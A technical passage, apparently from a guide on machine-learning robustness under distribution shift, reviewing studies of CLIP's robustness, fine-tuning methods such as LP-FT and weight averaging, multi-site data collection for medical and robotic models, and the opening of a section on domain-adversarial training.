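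The size of CLIP's advantage also depends on how researchers measure it. ImageNet is source data for an ImageNet model but not for CLIP. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and Balashankar, 2023) controlled for accuracy on several test sets that together covered the training data of all the models, and CLIP's gains in effective robustness shrank. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) notes that once YFCC images also count as source data, none of the models in that comparison is significantly more robust than the rest. CLIP may therefore have looked robust mainly because ImageNet's shifted test sets were less of a shift for it.

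### Generalization or coverage

CLIP may recognize a drawing of a dog because it learned what dogs look like from photographs, or because it saw many drawings of dogs. The difference matters to a team whose target domain is rare on the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested which explanation holds by removing drawings, paintings and other renditions from the pretraining data.

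LAION-Natural is a set of 57 million photographs filtered from about 200 million captioned web images in the public LAION collection. To build it, researchers labeled 19,000 of the images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and set a strict threshold that was right 98 percent of the time on validation images. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on LAION-Natural and on other sets of the same size. They also cleaned the test sets, because some that supposedly held only renditions included photographs, and vice versa.

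| Pretraining data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only (LAION-Natural) | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half without reducing accuracy on photographs. Adding more photographs did not help within the range they tried. From 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained on photographs kept only about 40 percent of the comparison model's accuracy on most rendition tests. An earlier study had removed only near-duplicates of the test images and found that CLIP still did well, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed that at least 6.4 percent of the remaining training images in that study were renditions.

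CLIP's performance on renditions therefore came mostly from having renditions in its training data. Training on photographs also helped, since 17.8 percent is far above chance, and models that began with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. On test sets of unusual photographs, the model trained on LAION-Natural had as much effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Varied photographs seem to prepare a model for other photographs much better than for drawings. Stained tissue also looks very different from most web photographs, so the size of a web collection is a poor guide to how well a model will handle a new hospital's slides.

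Pretraining on a much larger web dataset can add little robustness over pretraining on ImageNet. In the iWildCam task from WILDS, a model identifies 182 animal species in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras and is tested on cameras absent from the training data. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, fine-tuned many models on this task. Those pretrained on ImageNet had much more effective robustness than those trained from scratch. CLIP models, including three pretrained on 400 million images, lay on the same trend line as the ImageNet models, a result the paper calls preliminary. Their accuracy on new cameras was therefore about what that line would predict from their accuracy on the old ones, though a CLIP model could still be more accurate on both.

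The content of the pretraining images mattered surprisingly little for this task. Pretraining on ImageNet's 600 classes of objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on its 400 classes of animals. The number of images mattered most. Pretraining on 5,000 images gave no benefit, while 25,000, about a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, gave a clear one. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Fang and colleagues, because the subsampling they cite changed the amount of data for the task itself, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues changed the amount of pretraining before fine-tuning on a different task. Pretraining gave no extra effective robustness on the WILDS satellite images, where pretrained models lay on the same line as models trained from scratch.

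### Fine-tuning on data that pretraining taught poorly

Fine-tuning might teach a model what its pretraining missed, but standard benchmarks are poor tests of this because CLIP does well on many of them without fine-tuning. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the benchmarks' domains are not well separated and suggests that some of the test data may have leaked into CLIP's pretraining. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) accounted for pretraining in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* by dividing the test images according to how well the pretrained model had already learned them.

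They used five datasets from DomainBed, the benchmark collection of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. For each image they computed an alignment score, the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector of a caption naming its correct class:

score = (image vector · caption vector) / (length of image vector × length of caption vector).

(This "alignment" is between an image and its label, and has nothing to do with matching the features of different domains.) The procedure had four steps:

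1. Score every image with a CLIP-type model before any fine-tuning.
2. Discard images below 0.15, because too many of them had the wrong label, and images above 0.40, because these often contained the class name as written text.
3. Call the remaining images below 0.21 poorly learned and the rest well learned. Accuracy began to rise sharply at about this score, though Teterwak and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff is somewhat subjective.
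4. Fine-tune the same pretrained model on all but one domain, using images from both groups, and measure accuracy separately for each group in the domain left out.

The score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbor in the pretraining data did. Similar images in the pretraining data were not enough if the model had not learned to connect them with the right label.

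The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets. Target training, the last row, adds labeled images from the target domain.

| Method | Well learned | Poorly learned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| Final layer first (LP-FT) | 72.0% | 47.7% | 66.3% |
| Averaging weights during training (MPA) | 79.8% | 53.0% | 73.6% |
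| Staying close to pretrained features (MIRO) | 81.7% | 52.4% | 75.0% |
| MIRO and MPA together | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Target training | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the pretrained model worse on unseen domains by 6 points overall, and the feature-alignment method CORAL did slightly worse than that. The better methods all limit how much fine-tuning changes the model. They beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 13 points on well-learned images and 10 on poorly learned ones. On the poorly learned images, the best of them was still almost 19 points below training on the target domain. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly rely on what the model learned in pretraining and learn few new features that generalize.

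Some of the drop on poorly learned images occurs because the split also selects images that are hard for any model. Images often scored low when the object was small or shared the frame with other things, such as a car in front of a historic building. Accuracy on the poorly learned images fell 15 points even with target training, but it fell almost 28 with CLIPood, so difficulty alone can't explain CLIPood's drop.

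The averages also hide much worse results on one of the five datasets, TerraIncognita, which consists of wildlife-camera pictures. On its well-learned images, CLIPood reached 63.5 percent, compared with 93.4 percent for target training. On its poorly learned images, the best method reached 24.9 percent, compared with 83.2 percent for target training. Without TerraIncognita, the average gap between the best method and target training on poorly learned images falls from about 19 points to 9, and CLIPood almost matches target training on well-learned images (90.0 against 90.4 percent). A good pretrained model and careful fine-tuning can therefore nearly replace labeled target data for ordinary objects but not for wildlife-camera pictures, and a high alignment score does not indicate this limitation.

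### How fine-tuning destroys useful features

A small example shows how fine-tuning can make a good model worse. Suppose the right answer is a + b, where a and b are two measurements of an image. The pretrained network already computes a + b, and a new final layer multiplies it by a number v, which starts at 0. In the source data, b is always 0.

If the team freezes the network and trains only the final layer, v rises to 1. The output is then a + b, which is correct everywhere, including on target images where b is not 0.

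If the team trains everything at once, the network's weight on a changes along with v. Gradient descent with very small steps ends at v ≈ 0.79 and a weight on a of about 1.27. Their product is 1, so the model is perfect on the source. The weight on b stays at 1 because training on source images doesn't change it, so the output is a + 0.79b. The model underestimates the effect of b on every target image, and testing on source images can't reveal the error.

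*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) proves a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. It then compares three training methods on ten distribution shifts, including from drawings to photographs and from satellite images of North America to those of Africa and Europe.

| Training | Average source accuracy | Average target accuracy |
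|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Final layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Final layer first, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training the whole network gave higher source accuracy than training only the final layer, but target accuracy was 7 points lower. Even when Kumar and colleagues used target labels to choose the learning rate and when to stop training, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3 percent on the target, compared with 67.1 percent for training only the final layer. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on two targets that closely copied their source, and the theory predicts that training only the final layer will do better only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large.

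In the example, fine-tuning does not change the weight on b at all. In one of the tests on real networks, however, it moved the features of target images 89 percent as far as those of source images, so the linear theory probably describes only part of what goes wrong.

### Remedies

Kumar and colleagues propose training the final layer before unfreezing the rest of the network, a method they call LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning). In the example, fine-tuning then starts with v = 1. The source error is already zero, so there is no error left to reduce by changing the other weights. In the same test, LP-FT moved the features about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. Training one layer first adds little time, but the benefit varies. LP-FT gained almost 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning in Kumar and colleagues' experiments and less than 1 point in those of Teterwak and colleagues.

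**Averaging weights.** Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tune the model as usual and then average it, weight by weight, with the model they started from:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where θ₀ holds the pretrained weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, and α is between 0 and 1. The method is called WiSE-FT. Averaging two networks trained separately from random starting points gives a useless network, but here one network grew out of the other, and accuracy stays high all the way between them. With a large CLIP model and α = 0.5, the results were:

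- Zero-shot: 76.6 percent on ImageNet and an average of 73.4 percent on five shifted test sets.
- Fine-tuned: 86.2 and 68.6 percent.
- Averaged: 86.8 and 76.9 percent.

The averaged model beat both the pretrained and fine-tuned models. Wortsman and colleagues partly explain this using the simpler case where only the final layer changes, so averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs. The pretrained model tended to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the more reliable model tended to determine the averaged prediction. Averaging also helped on WILDS, by 6.2 points on wildlife camera images and 3.5 on satellite images, even though zero-shot CLIP scored below 30 percent on both.

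Another advantage is that α is easy to tune, because trying a new value requires no retraining. Ordinary fine-tuning is more sensitive to hyperparameters. Two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other differed by as much as 8 points under shift, a gap that a team tuning on held-out source data would not notice.

WiSE-FT needs a pretrained model that can classify before fine-tuning, and image-only models cannot. For these models, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) first trains a final layer on the frozen network, then fine-tunes the whole network from there and averages the weights of the two resulting models. MPA, in the table above, instead averages the weights from many points in a single fine-tuning run.

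**Staying close to the pretrained features.** A third approach adds a term to the training loss that penalizes moving away from the pretrained features. One such penalty is λ‖r − r₀‖², where r is the fine-tuned network's feature vector for an image and r₀ is the pretrained network's. MIRO uses a similar penalty based on a measure of shared information, and CLIPood combines weight averaging with a penalty on the outputs.

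*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis et al., 2026) measured how much each method preserves. A sparse autoencoder breaks a feature vector down into a few active components, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts such as "ladder" or "red paint". Morelli and colleagues trained one on the original CLIP model and checked which components remained active after fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning kept 19 percent of them, WiSE-FT 43 percent, and the penalty above 67 percent. The figure for ordinary fine-tuning may exaggerate the loss, because the autoencoder could no longer reconstruct the fine-tuned model's features at all and may have missed concepts that survived in a different form. Their own method penalizes activating components that were inactive for an image before fine-tuning, which lets the model reweight the concepts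 it already used but discourages new ones. It matched or exceeded the best existing methods on ImageNet's shifts, although they note that the simple penalty already recovers most of the robustness.

### Newer results

These problems persist in work from 2026. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compares fine-tuning methods for CLIP on ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.4 to 81.3 percent but lowered average accuracy on three shifted test sets from 62.6 to 60.4 percent. WiSE-FT reached 82.5 percent on ImageNet and averaged 66.6 percent on the shifted sets, where it beat several later methods. But it scored 2.5 points below zero-shot CLIP on photographs selected because they fool other models. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that existing methods gradually lose accuracy under shift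 as fine-tuning continues, and proposes a loss function that avoids this.

In two studies, fine-tuning did not reliably improve DINOv3, an image model that Meta trained without captions. *Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on cell microscopy, satellite images, wildlife cameras and chest X-rays. Fine-tuning the whole network gave inconsistent gains over training a small classifier on the frozen features, and did worse on the wildlife camera dataset, iWildCam. In *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025), fine-tuning on 720,000 real and AI-generated images did not help the model detect images from unfamiliar generators.

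The frozen model is not always the better choice. On TerraIncognita, ordinary fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy from 33.2 percent zero-shot to 39.0 percent. A classifier trained on CLIP's frozen features might have gained as much, so it makes sense to try both methods.

A newer model can still be a better starting point. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) trained models on X-rays from one collection and tested them on two others. At 512 × 512 pixels, DINOv3 was the best starting point on both, as it had been when the training and test X-rays came from the same collection. The ranking of models also stayed largely the same. On Camelyon17, by contrast, accuracy on the source data did not reliably predict accuracy on the target data.

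### Checking whether a model covers the target

A pretrained model's description is not enough to tell whether the model can handle images from a particular hospital or road. The developer may not have published the training data, and even if the data included similar images, the model may have learned them poorly. A team can test this directly with a few hundred labeled cases from the deployment setting. If it doesn't have those yet, it can leave the source domain most like the deployment setting out of fine-tuning and test on that instead.

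1. **Choose several candidates.** Include at least one model pretrained on similar images, such as a pathology foundation model for tissue slides. Set aside some of the labeled target cases for the final test.

2. **Train a final layer on each frozen model,** using source labels, and measure its accuracy on the source and the target. Report results by class and by condition, because an average over photographs and drawings would have hidden most of the weakness of LAION-Natural. Try some intermediate layers as well as the last one. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that they become more useful as the task's images depart from the pretraining data.

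3. **Train another final layer on target labels,** and test it on target patients whose cases it did not train on. For comparison, do the same with an equal number of source cases. If the target version does about as well as the source version, the frozen features probably contain the necessary information. A poor result in step 2 would then mean that the source data taught the final layer to use the wrong features. If the target version does much worse, the model probably doesn't cover the target, and the team should try another.

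4. **For a model with a text encoder, compare alignment scores** on labeled source and target cases. Much lower scores on the target are a warning. The cutoff of 0.21 applies to one model and one set of benchmarks, so the comparison matters more than the absolute value. High scores don't prove coverage, as TerraIncognita showed.

5. **Fine-tune the best candidate, final layer first,** then average the result with the model from before full fine-tuning, at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Choose among these, the frozen model and the fully fine-tuned one by accuracy on a held-out domain.

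6. **Measure the chosen version on the target cases set aside in step 1.** If it falls well short of the required accuracy, more fine-tuning on the same source data is unlikely to close the gap. On TerraIncognita, none of the methods that Teterwak and colleagues tried exceeded 59 percent, while adding labeled pictures from the target cameras brought accuracy to 92 percent.

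## Deciding what training data to collect

When fine-tuning cannot close the gap, as on TerraIncognita, a team needs more data. It can collect more examples from hospitals already in its dataset, add new hospitals, or collect examples of the conditions under which the model fails, such as an unfamiliar scanner. More examples from the same hospitals are usually the cheapest to collect, but they often help the least.

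### Why more examples stop helping

Suppose a detector has to learn a single number: how dark a nucleus must be to count as suspicious. Hospitals stain their slides differently, so the best cutoff varies from one hospital to another, with variance τ². Each labeled case gives a noisy estimate of its own hospital's best cutoff, with variance σ². If training in effect averages m cases from each of k hospitals, the learned cutoff varies around the average for all hospitals with variance

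τ²/k + σ²/(km).

More cases per hospital reduce σ²/(km) but leave τ²/k unchanged. With τ² = 9 and σ² = 900:

| Training data | τ²/k | σ²/(km) | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hospitals, 1,000 cases each | 3.0 | 0.30 | 3.30 |
| 3 hospitals, 10,000 cases each | 3.0 | 0.03 | 3.03 |
| 30 hospitals, 100 cases each | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Collecting ten times as many cases from the same three hospitals cuts the variance by 8 percent, while spreading the original 3,000 cases over 30 hospitals cuts it by 82 percent.

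The error at a new hospital falls less than this. That hospital's own best cutoff also differs from the average, which adds 9 to the expected squared error however much data the team has from elsewhere. Spreading 3,000 cases across 30 hospitals instead of three therefore reduces the total from 12.3 to 9.6. A neural network can do better than a fixed cutoff because it can adjust to the stain in each image, but it has to learn that adjustment from examples with many different stains.

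The formula also treats the hospitals as a random sample of the places where the team will use the model. Thirty hospitals with the same scanner provide no information about another scanner, so the team has to check whether the hospitals cover the conditions the model will meet in use, as well as how many hospitals there are.

### Experiments that separate quantity from variety

Robotics provides the cleanest evidence, because researchers can choose how many demonstrations to record and in how many environments. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) taught a robot arm to pour water and to place a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, they recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different bottle or mouse in each environment. They trained models on subsets of these data and tested them in eight new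 environments with new objects.

Performance kept improving with more environments, but extra demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 environments, performance leveled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per environment each time. Four people used this rule to collect data for folding towels and unplugging a charger in one afternoon, and the robot succeeded in about 90 percent of trials in new environments. Harder tasks may need more than 50 demonstrations per environment.

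Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, found the same pattern with small robots that drive on sidewalks. Members of the public steered the robots over the internet as a game, which produced 4,565 hours of driving, after cleaning, from 161 locations in 35 countries. The researchers trained 21 models on different numbers of locations and hours, and tested them in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. More driving at the same locations seemed to stop helping after about two hours per location. Adding locations continued to help, with the failure rate falling roughly in proportion to N^(−0.229), where N is the number of locations. Doubling the locations therefore cut failures by about 15 percent, and at that rate, halving failures would take about 21 times as many locations.

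Data from the deployment site still helped. Adding 25 hours from each test location reduced human interventions from 0.86 to 0.67 per 100 meters and raised the average distance before the first failure from 64 to 123 meters. This comparison favors local data somewhat, because at three of the four sites the added data included the test route itself. *π0.5* (2025), which describes a household robot, reports that a model trained in 104 locations did about as well as one trained in the test homes, but only when training also included data from other robots and the web.

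Controlled comparisons are rarer in medicine. *A multicenter clinical AI system study for detection and diagnosis* trained two models to classify liver lesions, one on 3,167 cases from a single hospital and the other on the same number from 15 hospitals. At three outside hospitals, the data from 15 hospitals raised accuracy from 84.6 to 89.1 percent, from 81.0 to 82.6, and from 80.1 to 81.3. The two smaller gains are well within the margins of error of about ±3 points.

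A larger study, *Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026), predicted kidney injury after heart surgery at US hospitals. Models that each hospital trained on its own data had an AUC of 0.770, and one model trained on data from 23 hospitals had an AUC of 0.856. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher risk than one without it. About half of the gain from growing the network from one hospital to 23 came with the first four hospitals. The number of patients grew along with the number of hospitals, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from more data and how much from more varied data.

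### Covering the right conditions

Varying training data in one respect may not make a model more robust to changes in another. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training on one object in more scenes raised success in new scenes by 36.5 points with one training method and 31 with another. With new objects, however, both methods produced worse results than the starting model, and only one recovered as the number of scenes grew.

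Pathology gives a similar example. In *Deep learning from routine histology improves risk stratification for biochemical recurrence*, Grisi, Faryna and colleagues (2026) predicted from tissue slides how soon prostate cancer would return after surgery. They trained models on 508 patients from one Dutch hospital, then added 298 patients from a multi-institution collection. The table shows the concordance index for two of the four pretrained encoders they tested. This index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order, and chance is 0.5.

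| Pretrained encoder | US test patients | Brazilian test patients | German test patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prost40M (about 2,000 prostate slides) | 0.573 → 0.685 | 0.496 → 0.663 | 0.626 → 0.682 |
| Virchow2 (3.1 million varied slides) | 0.701 → 0.655 | 0.663 → 0.621 | 0.671 → 0.713 |

The extra patients helped the narrowly pretrained encoder everywhere. Virchow2, which was pretrained on a wide range of slides, and the other two large encoders gained only on the German patients. The German hospital and the added collection both had more high-grade cancers than the Dutch hospital. Grisi and colleagues found that the Dutch data had skewed the models toward lower grades and that the new patients reduced this skew. A team that starts from a strong pretrained model may therefore gain little from general variety but still benefit from examples of a condition that its own data lack.

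Collecting more pretraining slides does not reliably make up for a lack of variety in them. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) found that pathology encoders trained on over 100 million image tiles performed about as well on new domains as those trained on far fewer. *HERO* (2026), which presents an encoder trained on about 575,000 slides, suggests that this is because the mix of scanners, stains and centers in the archive determines what the encoder treats as normal.

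### When adding a source does harm

Adding training data from more hospitals can also make a model worse. In the MIMIC collection of chest X-rays, 6.8 percent of images show pneumonia, compared with 1.3 percent in the NIH collection. A network trained on both can reduce its average loss by recognizing which collection an image came from and lowering the predicted probability of pneumonia for every NIH image. It will then miss more of the NIH patients who have pneumonia.

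A model can easily recognize an image's source. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a network to identify which of four collections an X-ray came from, using only an 8-by-8-pixel square from the center of the image. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

To measure the harm, they trained disease classifiers on one collection, with and without a second collection added, and tested them on both. They divided the test images into four groups (sick and healthy patients from each hospital) and recorded accuracy on the worst group. Adding the second collection lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43 percent), even though the added data came from one of the two hospitals in the test. When they kept the total number of training images fixed, worst-group accuracy fell in 51 percent of comparisons. In 37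 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the groups where guessing the diagnosis from the hospital gives the right answer and fell in the others, which is strong evidence that the models had learned this shortcut. The harm was usually greatest when the added collection had a lower disease rate than the original.

These results don't necessarily mean that the models became worse at ranking patients by risk. Adding healthy patients lowers predicted probabilities, so fewer sick patients score above a fixed threshold. Median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16 percent, and a lower threshold might have recovered some of the loss.

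Balancing the disease rates removes the direct link between hospital and disease. If 10 percent of images show disease at hospital A but only 200 of 10,000 do at hospital B, the team keeps all 200 diseased images from B and only 1,800 of its 9,800 healthy ones. Balancing improved results in 45 of the 47 cases where adding data had hurt, and in 33 of those the combined data then beat the single collection. But balancing also discards data, and it worsened results in 26 of the 61 cases where adding data had already helped. A team should therefore compare models trained on the original data, the combined data and the balanced data.

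Adding data can also do harm for reasons other than different disease rates. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals, using 1,500 patient stays from each for training. Adding data from one hospital raised another's AUC by 0.08 but lowered a third's by 0.01. Differences in death rates and demographics did not predict how well a model would transfer between hospitals. A classifier trained to tell two hospitals' records apart was a better guide. The more easily it could do so, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other. For one hospital, adding the three most similar hospitals raised AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. The correlation across all pairs had a magnitude of only 0.30, so the classifier is useful for choosing which sources to try first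 but not for rejecting one untested.

Shen and colleagues measured performance at a hospital that already had its own training data, where adding outside data can easily hurt performance. Cao and colleagues did the same, but no hospital in their study did best with its own model. Their hospitals were fairly similar, since all performed heart surgery, and many had few cases. The amount of outside data also matters. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, training on data from all seven hospitals raised AUC by 0.04 on average at both academic and community hospitals, but fine-tuning on increasing amounts of community data steadily reduced performance at the academic ones.

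Pooling training data from several hospitals is a sensible default when a model will be used at a new one. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) trained models on three intensive-care datasets and tested them on a fourth. The pooled model often matched the best single-source model, and a team could not have known in advance which source that would be. The pooled model also frequently overestimated risk, so its probabilities needed recalibrating at the new site.

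**Mixing web sources.** Web data for pretraining can have a similar problem. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six sources and found that none was best under every shift. Stock photographs from Shutterstock did best on sketches, while images from Reddit did best on objects in unusual positions. They then mixed 7.5 million images from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION. The mixture's effective robustness fell between those of the two sources, and it stayed there when they doubled the data to 30 million images. (Accuracy can still rise with more data.)

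This does not necessarily contradict the finding by Fang and colleagues that diverse data made CLIP robust, because mixing sources does not always add the kind of diversity a target requires. By contrast, Mayilvahanan and colleagues added drawings and other renditions, which their set of photographs lacked. Nguyen and colleagues also found a way to estimate the effective robustness a mixture would give without training a new model on it. They averaged the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, and got nearly the same effective robustness as training a new model on both.

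### A collection procedure

1. **Find the failing groups.** Label a random sample of deployment cases and compare error rates by site, scanner, patient age, disease grade and similar properties. Then check the cause with a method such as that of Cai and colleagues, because new images will not fix a changed labeling rule or a missing input.
2. **Estimate the gain per label** for each group, as described below.
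3. **Collect a small batch from many sites.** Take both sick and healthy patients from each site, and record where every case came from so that balancing remains possible.
4. **Retrain and retest on untouched domains.** Set aside some of the new sites for testing before training begins. Compare the new model with the old one group by group, including at the original hospitals, and leave out any source that does more harm than good.
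5. **Repeat** until the next batch would cost more than its expected gain is worth.

The group with the highest error rate is not always the best one to collect. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate the gain from data that a robotics team already has. For each factor, such as lighting or table height, they remove all the demonstrations that vary it, add them back in steps, and retrain and test the model each time. They then fit the curve

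success rate = 1 − a(n + r)^b,

where n is the number of demonstrations that vary this factor, r is the number of all other demonstrations, and a > 0 and b < 0 are fitted constants. Extending the curve by the planned number of new demonstrations gives the expected gain. Four values of n are often enough for a good fit.

In simulation, with 100 new demonstrations to allocate, this approach gave an average success rate of 66.9 percent over five tasks, compared with 55.4 percent for dividing the demonstrations equally and 58.5 percent for assigning them all to the factor with the lowest success rate. The method requires many training runs and some initial examples of each factor, so a hospital with no slides from a particular scanner would first have to collect a pilot batch. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) fits similar curves to estimate how much more data a driving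 system requires.

When more training data doesn't improve performance, the model may be the limiting factor. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) placed objects at random positions and found that SmolVLA, the weaker of two models in that setting, did not improve meaningfully when the training set grew from 10,000 to 100,000 robot trajectories.

The team should also weight each gain by how common the cases are and how harmful the errors are. Suppose an old scanner produces 25 percent of cases, and 500 new labels would reduce the error on them from 12 to 8 percent, which lowers overall error by 1 point. Badly preserved tissue accounts for 5 percent of cases, and 500 labels would reduce the error there from 30 to 28 percent, which lowers overall error by 0.1 points. Labeling cases from the old scanner is the better choice unless an error on badly preserved tissue is at least ten times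 as harmful, which it might be if those errors are missed cancers and the old scanner's are false alarms.

### Rare cases, augmentation and synthetic data

Random collection turns up few examples of a rare hazard. A team can instead search its records for likely examples, such as cases where a person took control or two models disagreed, and have experts label them. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that adding rare driving scenarios was more effective than adding random ones. Variety within a class may also help. Wen, Zhao and colleagues found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) that, with the number of images held fixed, more varied images of each class made CLIP's accuracy depend less on how common the class was.

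Adding rare cases changes the class frequencies, so the model will overestimate how often the hazard occurs. The team has to correct its predicted probabilities with Bayes' rule, as for label shift, and test the model on data with realistic frequencies.

Augmentation creates variety by altering existing examples. A pathology team can vary the strength of the two dyes in each patch, so one slide yields many plausible stains without any new labels. This works when the team knows how the target data may vary, can imitate that variation, and can keep the labels correct. For example, when Suomela and colleagues mirrored a sidewalk image, they also had to mirror the goal direction and the driver's steering.

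*Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) compared augmentation with adding more environments. With 10,000 environments, going from 5 to 20 altered versions of each scene raised the success rate at new camera angles from 38 to 48 percent. With ten versions per scene, going from 100 to 10,000 environments raised that rate from 27 to 43 percent. Augmentation gave a substantial gain for little effort, but new environments were still needed.

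Synthetic data can add conditions that are dangerous or expensive to record, such as a child running into traffic. *CityGen* (2026) generates street scenes that imitate a target city's buildings, vegetation and light but keep the road layout from a detailed map, so the existing labels still apply. Its object-detection score was low, at 13.1 out of 100 with all the original training data and 11.2 with a fifth of it. A generator can also only reproduce differences that its developers know about or that its own training data contain. Images that change only the scenery, for instance, would not show a new city's unfamiliar traffic rules. Teams should therefore test on real cases even if they train on synthetic ones.

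### Cost and privacy

A new hospital usually costs more than its labels, because someone has to negotiate access, convert the records and satisfy the privacy rules. Shen and colleagues note that such collaborations can take years to plan. If each hospital has a fixed cost F and each label costs c, the variance formula gives the most efficient number of labels per hospital:

m = √(Fσ²/(cτ²)).

With F = $20,000, c = $2 and the earlier variances, the best number of labels per hospital is 1,000. A budget of $220,000 then pays for ten hospitals and gives a variance of 0.99. Spending the same money on five hospitals would buy 12,000 labels from each, but the variance would be 1.82. If a new site costs almost nothing to add, such as another room for a portable robot gripper, the best number of examples per site is much smaller.

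Where privacy rules prevent hospitals from pooling patient records, they can share models instead. Cao and colleagues tested a method in which each hospital trains its own model and a second model learns to combine those models' predictions. It predicted any kidney injury with an AUC of 0.826, compared with 0.770 for the hospitals' separate models. Pooling the records gave an AUC 0.03 higher than the combined model's.

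Developers of commercial systems often collect data one site at a time. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes the current practice for self-driving cars as recording human drivers in each new city and fine-tuning on the recordings, which is slow and expensive. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes Pacmed Critical, which three Dutch hospitals use to help decide when a patient can leave intensive care. Each hospital's version relies on its own past and current records. Building a version for each hospital also takes time and money, and smaller hospitals may not have enough patients. In Cao and colleagues' network, five of the 23 hospitals had too few cases to train a model for kidney injury, but the pooled model reached an AUC above 0.80 at four of those five.

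## How invariance objectives work and when they fail

A team that cannot add more hospitals to its training data can try an invariance objective, which uses the record of which hospital each case came from to discourage a network from relying on whatever differs between hospitals. Some of these objectives also use unlabeled cases from the target hospital.

DANN, CORAL and IRM all treat a network as two parts. A feature extractor g turns an image x into a list of numbers z = g(x), and a classifier h turns z into a prediction. Only DANN and CORAL align z across domains.

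### DANN

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, added a second classifier that predicts from z whether a patch came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the feature extractor to make this prediction fail, on the reasoning that if no classifier can tell the domains apart, the features no longer reveal where a patch came from. The loss is

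L = (label loss on source) − λ × (domain loss on source and target),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The feature extractor and the label classifier minimize L. The domain classifier minimizes its own loss, which pushes L up. One training step works as follows:

1. Pass a batch of labeled source patches and a batch of unlabeled target patches through the feature extractor.
2. Compute the label loss on the source batch and the domain loss on both batches.
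3. Update the label classifier to reduce the label loss, and the domain classifier to reduce the domain loss.
4. Update each weight θ in the feature extractor by θ ← θ − μ(∂L_label/∂θ − λ ∂L_domain/∂θ), where μ is the learning rate.

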